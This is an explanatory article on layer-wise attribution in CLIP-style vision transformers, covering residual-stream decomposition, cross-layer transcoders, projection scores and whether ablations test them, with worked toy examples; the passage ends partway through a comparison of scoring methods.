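# Layer-wise attribution in vision transformers and how ablation tests it

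## How a vision transformer's final representation becomes a sum of layer outputs

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that software can use to classify the image, find similar ones or match it to a caption. The network builds this vector in layers, usually a dozen or more, and each layer adds its output to a running total. Because the final vector is a total, layer-wise attribution methods can assign each layer a share or a score for its contribution. Researchers usually check these results by ablation, which means replacing a layer's output with something uninformative, such as zero or the layer's average output over a dataset, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

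### Patches, tokens and blocks

The transformer was designed for machine translation and had seen only limited use on images when Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a standard one to them with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of fixed width, called a token. The model then adds a learned embedding for the patch's position to each token, because nothing else in the input indicates where the patch was. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 49 patch tokens if the patches are 32 pixels wide and 196 if they are 16 pixels wide.

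The class token, often written [CLS], is an extra token placed in front of the patch tokens. It corresponds to no patch, and its starting vector is a learned parameter that is identical for every image, so anything it holds about a particular image at the end must have come from the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use its last state as the representation of the image. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that a model's final representation may instead be the average over all tokens, or the average of the class token over all layers.

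Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, every head computes weights over all the tokens and outputs a weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors. The MLP block applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear function between them, to each token separately, so the class token can pick up image content only in attention blocks. A layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales each token's vector, precedes each block. The "Base" size has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, vectors of width 768 and 86 million parameters. ViT-B/32 is this size with patches 32 pixels wide.

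Layer-wise attribution is possible because residual connections add each block's output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every block takes its input from it and adds its output back to it. They studied small language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

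### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the work on decomposing image representations concerns CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image's vector and that of its own text, and to lower it for all mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

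CLIP models with a vision transformer as image encoder normalise the class token's last vector, then use a linear projection, the matrix P, to map it into the space that images and texts share. Here, "final representation" means the resulting vector.

A shared space for images and text allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples of the classes. One puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's final representation. To get probabilities, one multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. OpenAI capped the factor at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.02 between two similarities makes one class about seven times as probable as the other, so small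 changes to the final representation can change the probabilities considerably. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images.

### Unrolling the residual updates

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the two updates of layer l as

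$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

where $Z^{l}$ holds the vectors of all tokens after layer l, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the attention block. The notation hides the layer normalisation at the input of each block. That is harmless here, since the normalisation affects what a block outputs but not the fact that the outputs add.

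Take a model with two layers and follow the class token alone. Call its starting vector $z_0$, and call what the four blocks add to it $a_1$, $m_1$, $a_2$ and $m_2$ (a for attention, m for MLP). After the first attention block the class token is $z_0 + a_1$. After the first MLP block it is $z_0 + a_1 + m_1$. Two more additions finish the model, and because the projection is linear it applies to each piece separately:

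$$P(z_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2) = Pz_0 + Pa_1 + Pm_1 + Pa_2 + Pm_2$$

With L layers the same steps give

$$M(I) = Pz_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} Pa_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} Pm_l$$

for the representation M(I) of an image I. A 12-layer model has 25 terms: the starting vector, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. The first is the same for every image, so all the differences between images come from the other 24.

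In an example with invented numbers, the residual stream has three coordinates, and P keeps only the first two. The text embedding for "cat" points along the first coordinate, and the embedding for "dog" points along the second. The example omits the final normalisation for now.

| Term | Vector in the residual stream | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting class token, $z_0$ | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) |
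| Attention, layer 1, $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| MLP, layer 1, $m_1$ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Attention, layer 2, $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| MLP, layer 2, $m_2$ | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Sum | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 3) |

The vector (4, 3) has length 5, so its cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 with "cat" and 3/5 = 0.6 with "dog", and the model predicts "cat". The 0.8 is also a sum with one contribution from each term, (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5. However, the divisor 5 is the length of the whole vector, which no single term determines.

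Each attention term is itself a sum over heads and over the tokens that the class token attends to. In ViT-B/32, this gives 12 × 50 = 600 pieces per layer, which Gandelsman and colleagues use to study which heads and image regions matter. But a piece labeled "token 17" does not necessarily represent patch 17. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the label refers to a token at that block's input, and earlier attention blocks may already have mixed in content from anywhere in the image. They automate the derivation with an algorithm that works backwards from the output through the recorded computation, splitting every linear step into its summands until it reaches a nonlinear one. This yields the same kind of sum for vision transformers with more awkward architectures than CLIP's.

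Most of what the blocks output is not a separate term in the sum. In ViT-B/32, each MLP block outputs 50 vectors per image, one for each token, and only the class token's vector is a term. The other 49 can affect the final representation only through a later attention block. No attention block follows the last MLP block, so its other 49 vectors have no effect on the final representation.

### The final layer normalisation

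CLIP applies one more layer normalisation between the last addition and the projection, and at this point the tidy derivation above stops being true. For a vector x, layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and * multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the standard deviation cannot be split up this way because it depends on all the terms together, including how much they reinforce or cancel each other.

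Suppose the sum has two terms, u = (3, −3, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1, −1), with γ = 1 and β = ε = 0. The sum (3, −3, 1, −1) has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24, so its normalised form is (1.34, −1.34, 0.45, −0.45). Normalising u and v separately gives (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41). These don't add up to the normalised sum, and they are equally large, although v is a third the size of u.

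The remedy, in the appendix to the 2023 paper by Gandelsman and colleagues, is to run the image through the model once, record μ and σ, and from then on treat them as constants. The formula then rearranges into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right] * x - \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right]$$

The first bracket is now a fixed multiplier for each coordinate, and one can absorb it into P. The second is a fixed vector that belongs to no particular layer. Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among the attention pieces, but listing it as a separate term would give the same total. In the example, dividing both terms by the observed 2.24 gives (1.34, −1.34, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.45, −0.45), which add up exactly to the normalized vector.

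The sum is exact for that one image. σ differs between images, so the same vector from the same layer can count for more in one image than in another. Elhage and colleagues note the same limitation in language models, where layer normalisation merges into the neighbouring weights only "up to a variable scaling". The recorded values also describe the sum with every term present. If u is removed from the example, the frozen scale leaves v at (0, 0, 0.45, −0.45), whereas recomputing the normalisation gives (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41). Part of this difference doesn't affect CLIP's classifications, because cosine similarity ignores length, but the mean and β prevent it from disappearing entirely. Anyone who removes terms from the sum therefore has to choose between keeping the recorded values and recomputing them.

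### Direct, indirect and total effects

In the toy model, the first MLP block's term, (0, 0, 1), lies wholly in the coordinate that P discards, so it contributes nothing to the final representation. The second MLP block outputs twice the value of the third coordinate along the "cat" direction, which is why its term is (2, 0, 0).

The effect of deleting $m_1$ depends on when we delete it. If we remove it from the finished sum and leave every other term as it was, the projected vector is still (4, 3) and the prediction doesn't change. If we remove it during the computation, when the block would have written it, the second MLP block receives a zero in the third coordinate and outputs zero. The projected vector becomes (2, 3), with cosine similarities of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.83 for "dog", so the model predicts "dog".

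The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when only its term in the final sum changes. The total effect is the change when the component's output changes and every later layer recomputes. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, which is the part that passes through later layers. Before normalisation, the total change in the sum is exactly the change in the component's own term plus the changes it causes in all later terms. In the toy model, $m_1$ has a direct effect of zero, so its total effect of (−2, 0) is all indirect. Nothing comes after $m_2$, so its direct and total effects are both (−2, 0).

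The total effects of the two MLP blocks therefore add up to 4 units along the "cat" direction, although their terms put only 2 units there. Because total effects count the same contribution once for each component on its route, they don't divide the output into shares as direct contributions do. But direct contributions give all the credit to whichever component wrote last.

Papers use the term "indirect effect" inconsistently. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) used it in the sense above, for one layer's influence on a later layer, and set such effects aside. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used it for the overall change in the output after an intervention on a neuron, which is the total effect. They also isolated the second-order effect, which is the part of a neuron's influence that passes through the later attention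 heads and from there directly to the output. They studied it because the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP blocks are nearly constant across images, so those blocks would seem to do very little if only direct effects were measured.

### Exactness and faithfulness

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and no single test captures all of that. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurable definition. It treats a vision transformer as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. It calls a subset of the edges faithful for a task if restricting the computation to that subset keeps performance within a small tolerance ε of the full model's. The signals on all other edges are replaced with those from an edited copy of the image, in which software has erased the object and filled in the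 background.

By this definition, we can remove the edge from $m_1$ to the output of the toy model without loss, but we must keep the edge from $m_1$ to the second MLP block. Scores for the terms of the final sum don't include an entry for that second edge, so they can be correct about the sum and still leave out a block whose removal flips the prediction.

Any network whose layers all produce vectors of the same width has an exact sum, with or without residual connections. If you subtract each layer's state from the next and add all the differences to the starting state, the intermediate states cancel and leave the final one. In a residual network, each difference is also the actual output of identifiable blocks. But the sum is exact whether 25 terms contribute equally, one contributes nearly everything, or large terms cancel each other. Measurements are therefore needed to show whether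 a few terms dominate and whether the model depends on the terms with the highest scores, because the exactness of the sum is not evidence for either.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) report that CLIP's final representation is "concentrated in a smaller set of dominant layer-wise terms", and that removing or keeping those terms confirms that the scores are faithful. They use terms from a cross-layer transcoder rather than the 25 above. The transcoder is a separately trained sparse model that rebuilds each MLP output as a sum of contributions from that layer and earlier ones. They remove terms from the rebuilt output of the last MLP block. In the residual sum of a 12-layer CLIP model, that output is a single term, $m_{12}$, while the ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the direct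 effect to the last four attention layers. The 2026 claim therefore depends on how far a result about the makeup of $m_{12}$ carries over to the final representation, and on whether removing terms can show that the scores are faithful.

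## How a cross-layer transcoder divides one layer's output among earlier layers

The last MLP block takes in the running sum of everything before it, so each earlier layer can contribute to its output, $m_{12}$. These contributions can't be separated exactly because the MLP is nonlinear, which means its output for a sum of vectors differs from the sum of its outputs for each vector. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore divide their cross-layer transcoder's prediction of $m_{12}$, because that prediction is a sum by construction.

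### Transcoders for a single layer

The method grew out of the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed for language models. A transcoder is a wide, sparse stand-in for one MLP block. It takes the block's input x and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

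ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature adds the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, multiplied by its activation, to the output. A transcoder has far more features than a token vector has entries, but only a few are active for any one token. Training minimises the squared distance between TC(x) and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

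Researchers train transcoders to get features that people can interpret, because a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features without knowing which method had produced them, and found an interpretable pattern in 41. Features from a sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, did about as well, with 38 out of 50. But only a transcoder can replace an MLP block, because it learns to compute the block's output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same vectors it receives.

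### One decoder for every later layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features of one layer help to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The version for vision transformers first encodes the MLP input at each layer i:

$$z_i = \phi(x_i E_i)$$

Here $x_i$ holds one vector per token, taken after the attention block and the layer normalisation that precedes the MLP. $E_i$ is the encoder matrix, and φ is a rule that sets most features to zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer j is then

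$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i\, W^{i \to j}$$

with a separate decoder matrix for each pair of source layer i and target layer j. The prediction for layer 1 has one term and the prediction for layer 12 has twelve, which makes 78 decoders in total.

A small example with invented numbers has two layers and one active feature in each. The feature at layer 1 has activation 2, and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 1 and (0.5, 1) for layer 2. The feature at layer 2 has activation 3 and decoder vector (1, 0). The predicted output of the first MLP block is 2 · (1, 0) = (2, 0). For the second block it is

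$$2\cdot(0.5,\,1) + 3\cdot(1,\,0) = (1,\,2) + (3,\,0) = (4,\,2)$$

so (1, 2) is the term of source layer 1 and (3, 0) is the term of source layer 2. If the real MLP output was (4.1, 1.8), the remainder of (0.1, −0.2) belongs to neither.

A per-layer transcoder is the special case with no decoders for which i < j. It would have to produce all of (4, 2) from layer 2's features, so the output would not be divided among layers.

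The formulas published by Chatzoudis and colleagues contain no bias vectors, unlike those of Dunefsky and colleagues. A decoder bias can supply the part of an MLP output that is the same for every image, without crediting it to any layer. Without a bias, the features have to produce that part, so it is included in the terms for those features' source layers.

Language models often repeat a computation over several layers, and Ameisen and colleagues wanted shorter explanations of what the models do. On a prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needed only features at layer 1. The researchers also ran a "replacement model", in which CLT predictions replace all the MLP outputs and attention works as usual. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer language model had ten million features.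 Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Because 50% leaves a large gap, they used a corrected version to explain single prompts. It adds each reconstruction error back as a separate term and holds attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values, so it reproduces the original output exactly. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how the active features, input tokens and error terms influence one another and the output. The vision study also uses a CLT and a replacement model, but no error terms.

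### Three rules for sparsity

Suppose that four features have the values (0.9, −1.4, 0.3, 0.1) before the rule φ applies.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and keeps only values above it. If every threshold is 0.5, the result is (0.9, 0, 0, 0). The number of active features can vary from token to token. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so training approximates one with a straight-through estimator.

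ReLU-Top-k discards negative values and keeps the k largest of the rest. With k = 2, it gives (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0). Abs-Top-k keeps the k values with the largest absolute value, along with their signs, which gives (0.9, −1.4, 0, 0). Chatzoudis and colleagues set k to 128.

The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}_j - y_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{L} R(z_j)$$

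where $y_j$ is the true MLP output and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty R. The two Top-k rules need no penalty, because they limit the number of active features directly. For JumpReLU, R is the average over features of

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_f\rVert\,|z_f|\big)$$

where $z_f$ is the activation of feature f, $W_f$ joins all its decoder vectors end to end, and c controls how steeply the penalty rises. A feature that adds large vectors to many layers therefore costs more than one with a small effect on a single layer. The tanh function levels off at 1, so beyond some point a stronger activation costs almost nothing extra.

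### Training and reconstruction quality

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained CLTs on two CLIP image encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, without changing the encoders. They used CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). They trained 18 CLTs, one for each combination of encoder, dataset and sparsity rule. Training ran for 10 epochs, or passes over the dataset, with an expansion factor of 16. If that factor multiplies the token width of 768, each layer has 12,288 features, of which the Top-k rules leave about 1% active. Each CLT's encoders and decoders would then hold about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the image encoder.

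The CLTs were trained only on inputs recorded from the unmodified model, a practice called teacher forcing. The loss weights all tokens equally, so the class token supplies one of every 50 training vectors in ViT-B/32 and one of every 197 in ViT-B/16.

The main measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the true MLP outputs that the predictions capture. A perfect match scores 1, and always predicting the average output scores 0. Averaged over layers and tokens, R² ranges from 0.85 (Abs-Top-k on ImageNet-100 with ViT-B/32) to 0.95 (JumpReLU on COCO with ViT-B/16). ViT-B/16 scores higher than ViT-B/32 in every pairing. The researchers suspect that its smaller patches produce simpler vectors, but they did not test this.

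For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 with ReLU-Top-k, R² is at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but falls to about 0.86 around layers 8 to 10, a drop that the averages don't show. With the other two rules, it falls to between 0.80 and 0.84 in those layers. These figures are averaged over all tokens, most of which are patch tokens, so a CLT could do noticeably better or worse on the class token without changing them much.

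### Replacing the MLP blocks

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely a transcoder matches the output of each MLP block. Replacement is how closely the whole model behaves like the original after transcoders replace the MLP blocks, and measuring this requires metrics such as KL divergence and agreement on the top prediction.

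Chatzoudis and colleagues test replacement by substituting CLT predictions for the MLP outputs from some layer onwards, either for the class token, for the patch tokens or for both. The attention blocks stay in place. The altered vectors pass to the next layer, where the CLT encodes them again:

$$z'_i = \phi(x'_i E_i)$$

Primed values come from the altered run. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for ViT-B/32 with ReLU-Top-k when all twelve MLP blocks are replaced, with per-layer transcoders for comparison.

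| Dataset | Original | Class token, per-layer | Class token, CLT | All tokens, per-layer | All tokens, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.40% | 61.74% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.46% | 80.86% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

Replacing the class token's MLP outputs barely changes accuracy, but replacing those of all tokens lowers it by more than ten points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Nearly all of that loss comes from the patch tokens, since replacing only their outputs also gives 51.12% on CIFAR-100. The early layers matter most. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 54.84% if the first three layers keep their original MLP blocks and 62.08% if the first seven do.

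An error in one layer's predicted output compounds because it changes the residual stream, so later attention and MLP blocks receive inputs that differ from the original model's. The CLT was trained only on clean inputs, so it also has to encode vectors unlike those in its training data. Transcoders have this weakness in general. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that transcoders for a small language model overfit their training objective, so a transcoder that succeeds under one protocol may fail under another.

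In a CLT, if the features at layer 3 are wrong, for example, the decoders also pass the error directly into the predictions for layers 4 to 12. This may be why the CLT does slightly worse than per-layer transcoders when all twelve MLP blocks are replaced, although no experiment isolates the cause. It would also fit the good results for late layers, because the features from the first seven layers are still exact when only the last five MLP blocks are replaced.

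The comparison favors the CLT more than it seems to. With k = 128, a per-layer transcoder builds the last MLP output from 128 features, while the CLT can use 128 from each of twelve layers, or 1,536 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues adjust for this in their own comparison by counting the features used to reconstruct each output. Even with up to twelve times as many features, the CLT has no clear advantage in replacement here. In the language models of Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, CLTs matched the original model's predictions more often than per-layer transcoders did. Chatzoudis and colleagues prefer the CLT because only it provides terms for earlier layers.

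Full replacement can work better than it does here. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders with k = 1,024 on a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Replacing all twelve MLP blocks only lowered accuracy on a set of icons from 74.3% to 72.9%. They allowed eight times as many active features as here, but the images, classes and model weights were also different, so it's unclear how much the extra features helped.

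R² is a poor guide to how well a transcoder preserves accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, the JumpReLU and ReLU-Top-k transcoders have almost the same R² (0.9366 and 0.9369), but replacing all MLP outputs with their reconstructions lowers accuracy from 65.97% to 62.45% with JumpReLU and to 58.82% with ReLU-Top-k.

Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that replacing only the class token's MLP outputs does little harm because their terms are spread over many source layers, so an error in one layer matters less. A simpler explanation is that the other 49 of the 50 tokens in ViT-B/32 still pass through the original MLP blocks, and every attention block brings the class token nearly correct information from them. The earlier finding that the direct contributions of the class token's MLP outputs hardly vary between images also suggests that these outputs may not matter much for classification. Replacing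 them with their dataset average would have tested this, but the accuracy tables include no such baseline.

The paper describes the evaluation as using "the same test splits used for training CLTs", which probably means test splits of the same datasets. Taken literally, it would mean that the CLTs had already seen the test images.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy stays the same if a replacement breaks some correct predictions and fixes an equal number of wrong ones. For ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the paper's supplement reports two measures that detect such changes. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, and KL divergence measures how far all the class probabilities move.

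| MLP outputs replaced | Change in accuracy (points) | Flip rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, all 12 layers | +0.07 | 10.4% | 0.034 |
| Class token, last 5 layers | +0.01 | 9.5% | 0.030 |
| Class token, last layer | −0.04 | 5.4% | 0.010 |
| Patch tokens, all 12 layers | −11.1 | 35.2% | 0.412 |
| Patch tokens, last 5 layers | +0.05 | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patch tokens, last 2 layers | −0.13 | 2.5% | 0.002 |

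Replacing MLP outputs can change many predictions while barely changing accuracy. On CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, replacing the class token's MLP outputs in all layers changes about 1,040 predictions, for a net gain of seven correct answers. Replacing the patch tokens' MLP outputs in the last five layers changes about 1,500 predictions, for a net gain of five.

Chatzoudis and colleagues don't say which sparsity rule these figures belong to, and the accuracy changes don't match those for any of the three rules in their other tables. For patch tokens in all layers, for example, those tables show accuracy falling by 10.5 points with ReLU-Top-k and by at least 12 with the other two rules. The figures are still good evidence that accuracy conceals changes, but they can't be reliably matched to a particular CLT.

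The same reasoning applies when accuracy rises. With Abs-Top-k, replacing the patch tokens' MLP outputs in the last four layers of ViT-B/32 raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.65% to 63.53%. The paper counts such gains in the CLTs' favour. They might be welcome in a classifier, but a model that stands in for another to explain it should make the same mistakes, and the higher accuracy shows that this one does not.

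The row for the last layer matters most for later ablations because they remove terms only from the prediction for that layer. R² is highest there, but replacing the class token's output with the prediction still changes 5.4% of the model's class predictions, even with no terms removed.

### Which part of the representation gets divided

For the class token, the CLT splits the last MLP output as

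$$m_{12} = c_{1\to12} + c_{2\to12} + \dots + c_{12\to12} + e$$

where $c_{i\to12}$ is the term of source layer i, from the class token's row of $z_i W^{i\to12}$, and e is the reconstruction error. This divides one of the 25 terms in the residual sum. Using all 78 decoders, one could divide the other eleven MLP outputs in the same way. The starting vector and the twelve attention outputs would remain whole, because the CLT has no features or decoders for them. Chatzoudis and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that CLTs model only the MLP pathway.

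Attention affects the terms indirectly. The input to the encoder at layer 3 includes everything that the first three attention blocks have added to the token, and the features computed from it go into the term for source layer 3. The label therefore identifies the layer where the encoder took its input, though the information may have entered the token earlier. The decoders don't move information between tokens, so if a patch token holds a useful detail after layer 1 and attention doesn't copy it to the class token until layer 9, the class token's terms can reflect that detail only from source layer 9 onwards.

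*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so its features describe the accumulated sum, including what attention has added, and not only MLP outputs. It then estimates how strongly features in one layer influence features in the next. This covers more of the model's computation, but it produces a graph of estimated influences and doesn't divide a vector among layers. A CLT does provide vectors that add up, and each can be scored against their sum, but the scores don't show whether training assigned the vectors to the right layers.

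## How each layer's term is scored

For one token of one image, the CLT's prediction of the last MLP output is a sum of twelve vectors, one for each source layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues reduce each vector to a single number, the projection score, and rank the layers by it. In their ablations, they use this ranking to choose which vectors to remove.

### The projection score

Call the predicted output ŷ and its terms $c_1, \dots, c_L$. The score of term i is

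$$s_i = \frac{c_i \cdot \hat{y}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2}$$

where the numerator is an inner product and the denominator is the squared length of ŷ. To picture it, drop a perpendicular from the tip of $c_i$ onto the line through ŷ. The score is the point where it lands, on a scale where 0 is the start of ŷ and 1 is its tip.

The scores of a token add up to 1 because the inner product distributes over addition:

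$$\sum_i s_i = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right) \cdot \hat{y}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2} = \frac{\hat{y} \cdot \hat{y}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2} = 1$$

The scores therefore still add up to 1 when averaged over tokens and images. They also add up to 1 for a CLT that reconstructs the MLP output badly, because the reconstruction error is not one of the terms.

The formula is older than its use in vision. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, applied it to the language model BERT, dividing each output vector among the input embedding, the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the bias vectors. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, studied its two factors separately:

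$$s_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert} \times \cos(c_i, \hat{y})$$

A term thus scores high if it is long and points roughly the same way as the sum.

A score is negative when the term and the sum are more than 90 degrees apart. A score is above 1 when other terms cancel part of a large term. For example, the terms (5, 0) and (−4, 0) sum to (1, 0), and their scores are 5 and −4. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of the output that a source layer explains, which makes sense only if all the scores lie between 0 and 1. They call negative scores "a form of inter-layer redundancy", but "cancellation" seems a better word, because a layer with a negative score offsets some of what the other layers supply rather than supplying it again.

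They also wrongly infer from a score near zero that a layer has negligible influence. For example, the terms (0, 5) and (2, −5) add up to (2, 0). The first term is perpendicular to this sum, so it scores exactly 0. Without it, the sum would be (2, −5), which is more than twice as long and has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the original.

### Why removal partly agrees with the score by arithmetic

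If we delete $c_i$ from the sum and leave the other terms alone, the projection of what remains onto the original ŷ is

$$\frac{(\hat{y} - c_i) \cdot \hat{y}}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2} = 1 - s_i$$

Deleting term $i$ lowers the projection from 1 to $1 - s_i$, and deleting several terms lowers it by the sum of their scores. Therefore, even if the twelve terms were random vectors, deleting the top-scored term would reduce the projection more than deleting any other single term, and keeping the four top-scored terms would preserve more of it than keeping any other four.

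*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a property called sensitivity-n, which holds when the scores of any n input features add up to the change in the output from removing those features together. Several common methods give identical scores and have this property for every n if the output is linear in the features, but if it is not, any method that assigns each feature one fixed number must violate the property for some single feature or some pair.

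The projection onto a fixed ŷ is linear in the terms, so an ablation measured by that projection is guaranteed to agree with the scores. CLIP's class probabilities are not linear in the terms, because a layer normalisation, a cosine similarity and a softmax follow the last MLP output. An ablation measured by accuracy or KL divergence can therefore disagree with the scores, which makes it a real test of them. Some agreement is still likely even if the scores have no special merit, because deleting a large part of ŷ usually moves the final representation further than deleting a small part.

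### A top-scored term without class evidence

Suppose ŷ has three terms, a = (3, 0), b = (1, 2) and c = (0, −1), and a is identical for every image. The sum is (4, 1), with squared length 17. The inner products with the sum are 12 for a, 6 for b and −1 for c. Dividing each by 17 gives scores of about 0.71, 0.35 and −0.06.

Now suppose all the evidence about the class lies on the second axis, with "cat" at (0, 1) and "dog" at (0, −1). For simplicity, we treat the sum as the final representation. Its second coordinate is positive, so the model predicts "cat". Removing a leaves (1, 1), and the prediction is still "cat". Removing b leaves (3, −1), and the prediction changes to "dog", although b has half the score of a. Keeping only a, which has 71% of the total score, leaves (3, 0), and the two classes tie.

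A large constant term in ŷ is plausible for CLIP, because the direct contributions of its MLP blocks vary little between images and the CLTs have no bias vectors to supply the constant. If most of ŷ is constant, the projection scores will mostly show which layers supply that constant part.

Mickus and colleagues found that the bias term in BERT, which varies between words only through the normalisation, made up to 23% of the output by the projection score. A classifier trained on this term alone identified 9.7% of the target words, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the full vector. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time.

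Leaving out the bias term lowered the accuracy of BERT's own output layer from 57.3% to 32.5%, but a classifier trained from scratch without the term still reached 55.5%. The term held hardly any information about the word, even though the output layer depended on it. So a drop in accuracy after removing a high-scoring term doesn't show that the term carried information about the input. Replacing the term with its dataset average instead of zero would leave the constant part in place.

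### Other ways to score a term

For a second image, a stays the same, b is (1, −2) and c is (0, 1). The sum is (4, −1) and the model predicts "dog", but the projection scores are again 12/17, 6/17 and −1/17. Other scores reflect this difference or ignore the constant term. The first three rows of the table refer to the first image, and the last two compare both images.

| Score | a | b | c | Total |
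|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection score | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 1 |
| Length | 3 | 2.24 | 1 | 6.24 |
| Projection onto "cat" | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Share of variance between images | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Correlation with the sum along "cat" | undefined | 1 | −1 | not additive |

**Length** measures how much a layer writes, regardless of direction. It can't be negative, and the terms' lengths generally don't add up to the length of their sum. Here the lengths total 6.24, while the sum (4, 1) has length 4.12. Two long terms that cancel each other would both rank near the top.

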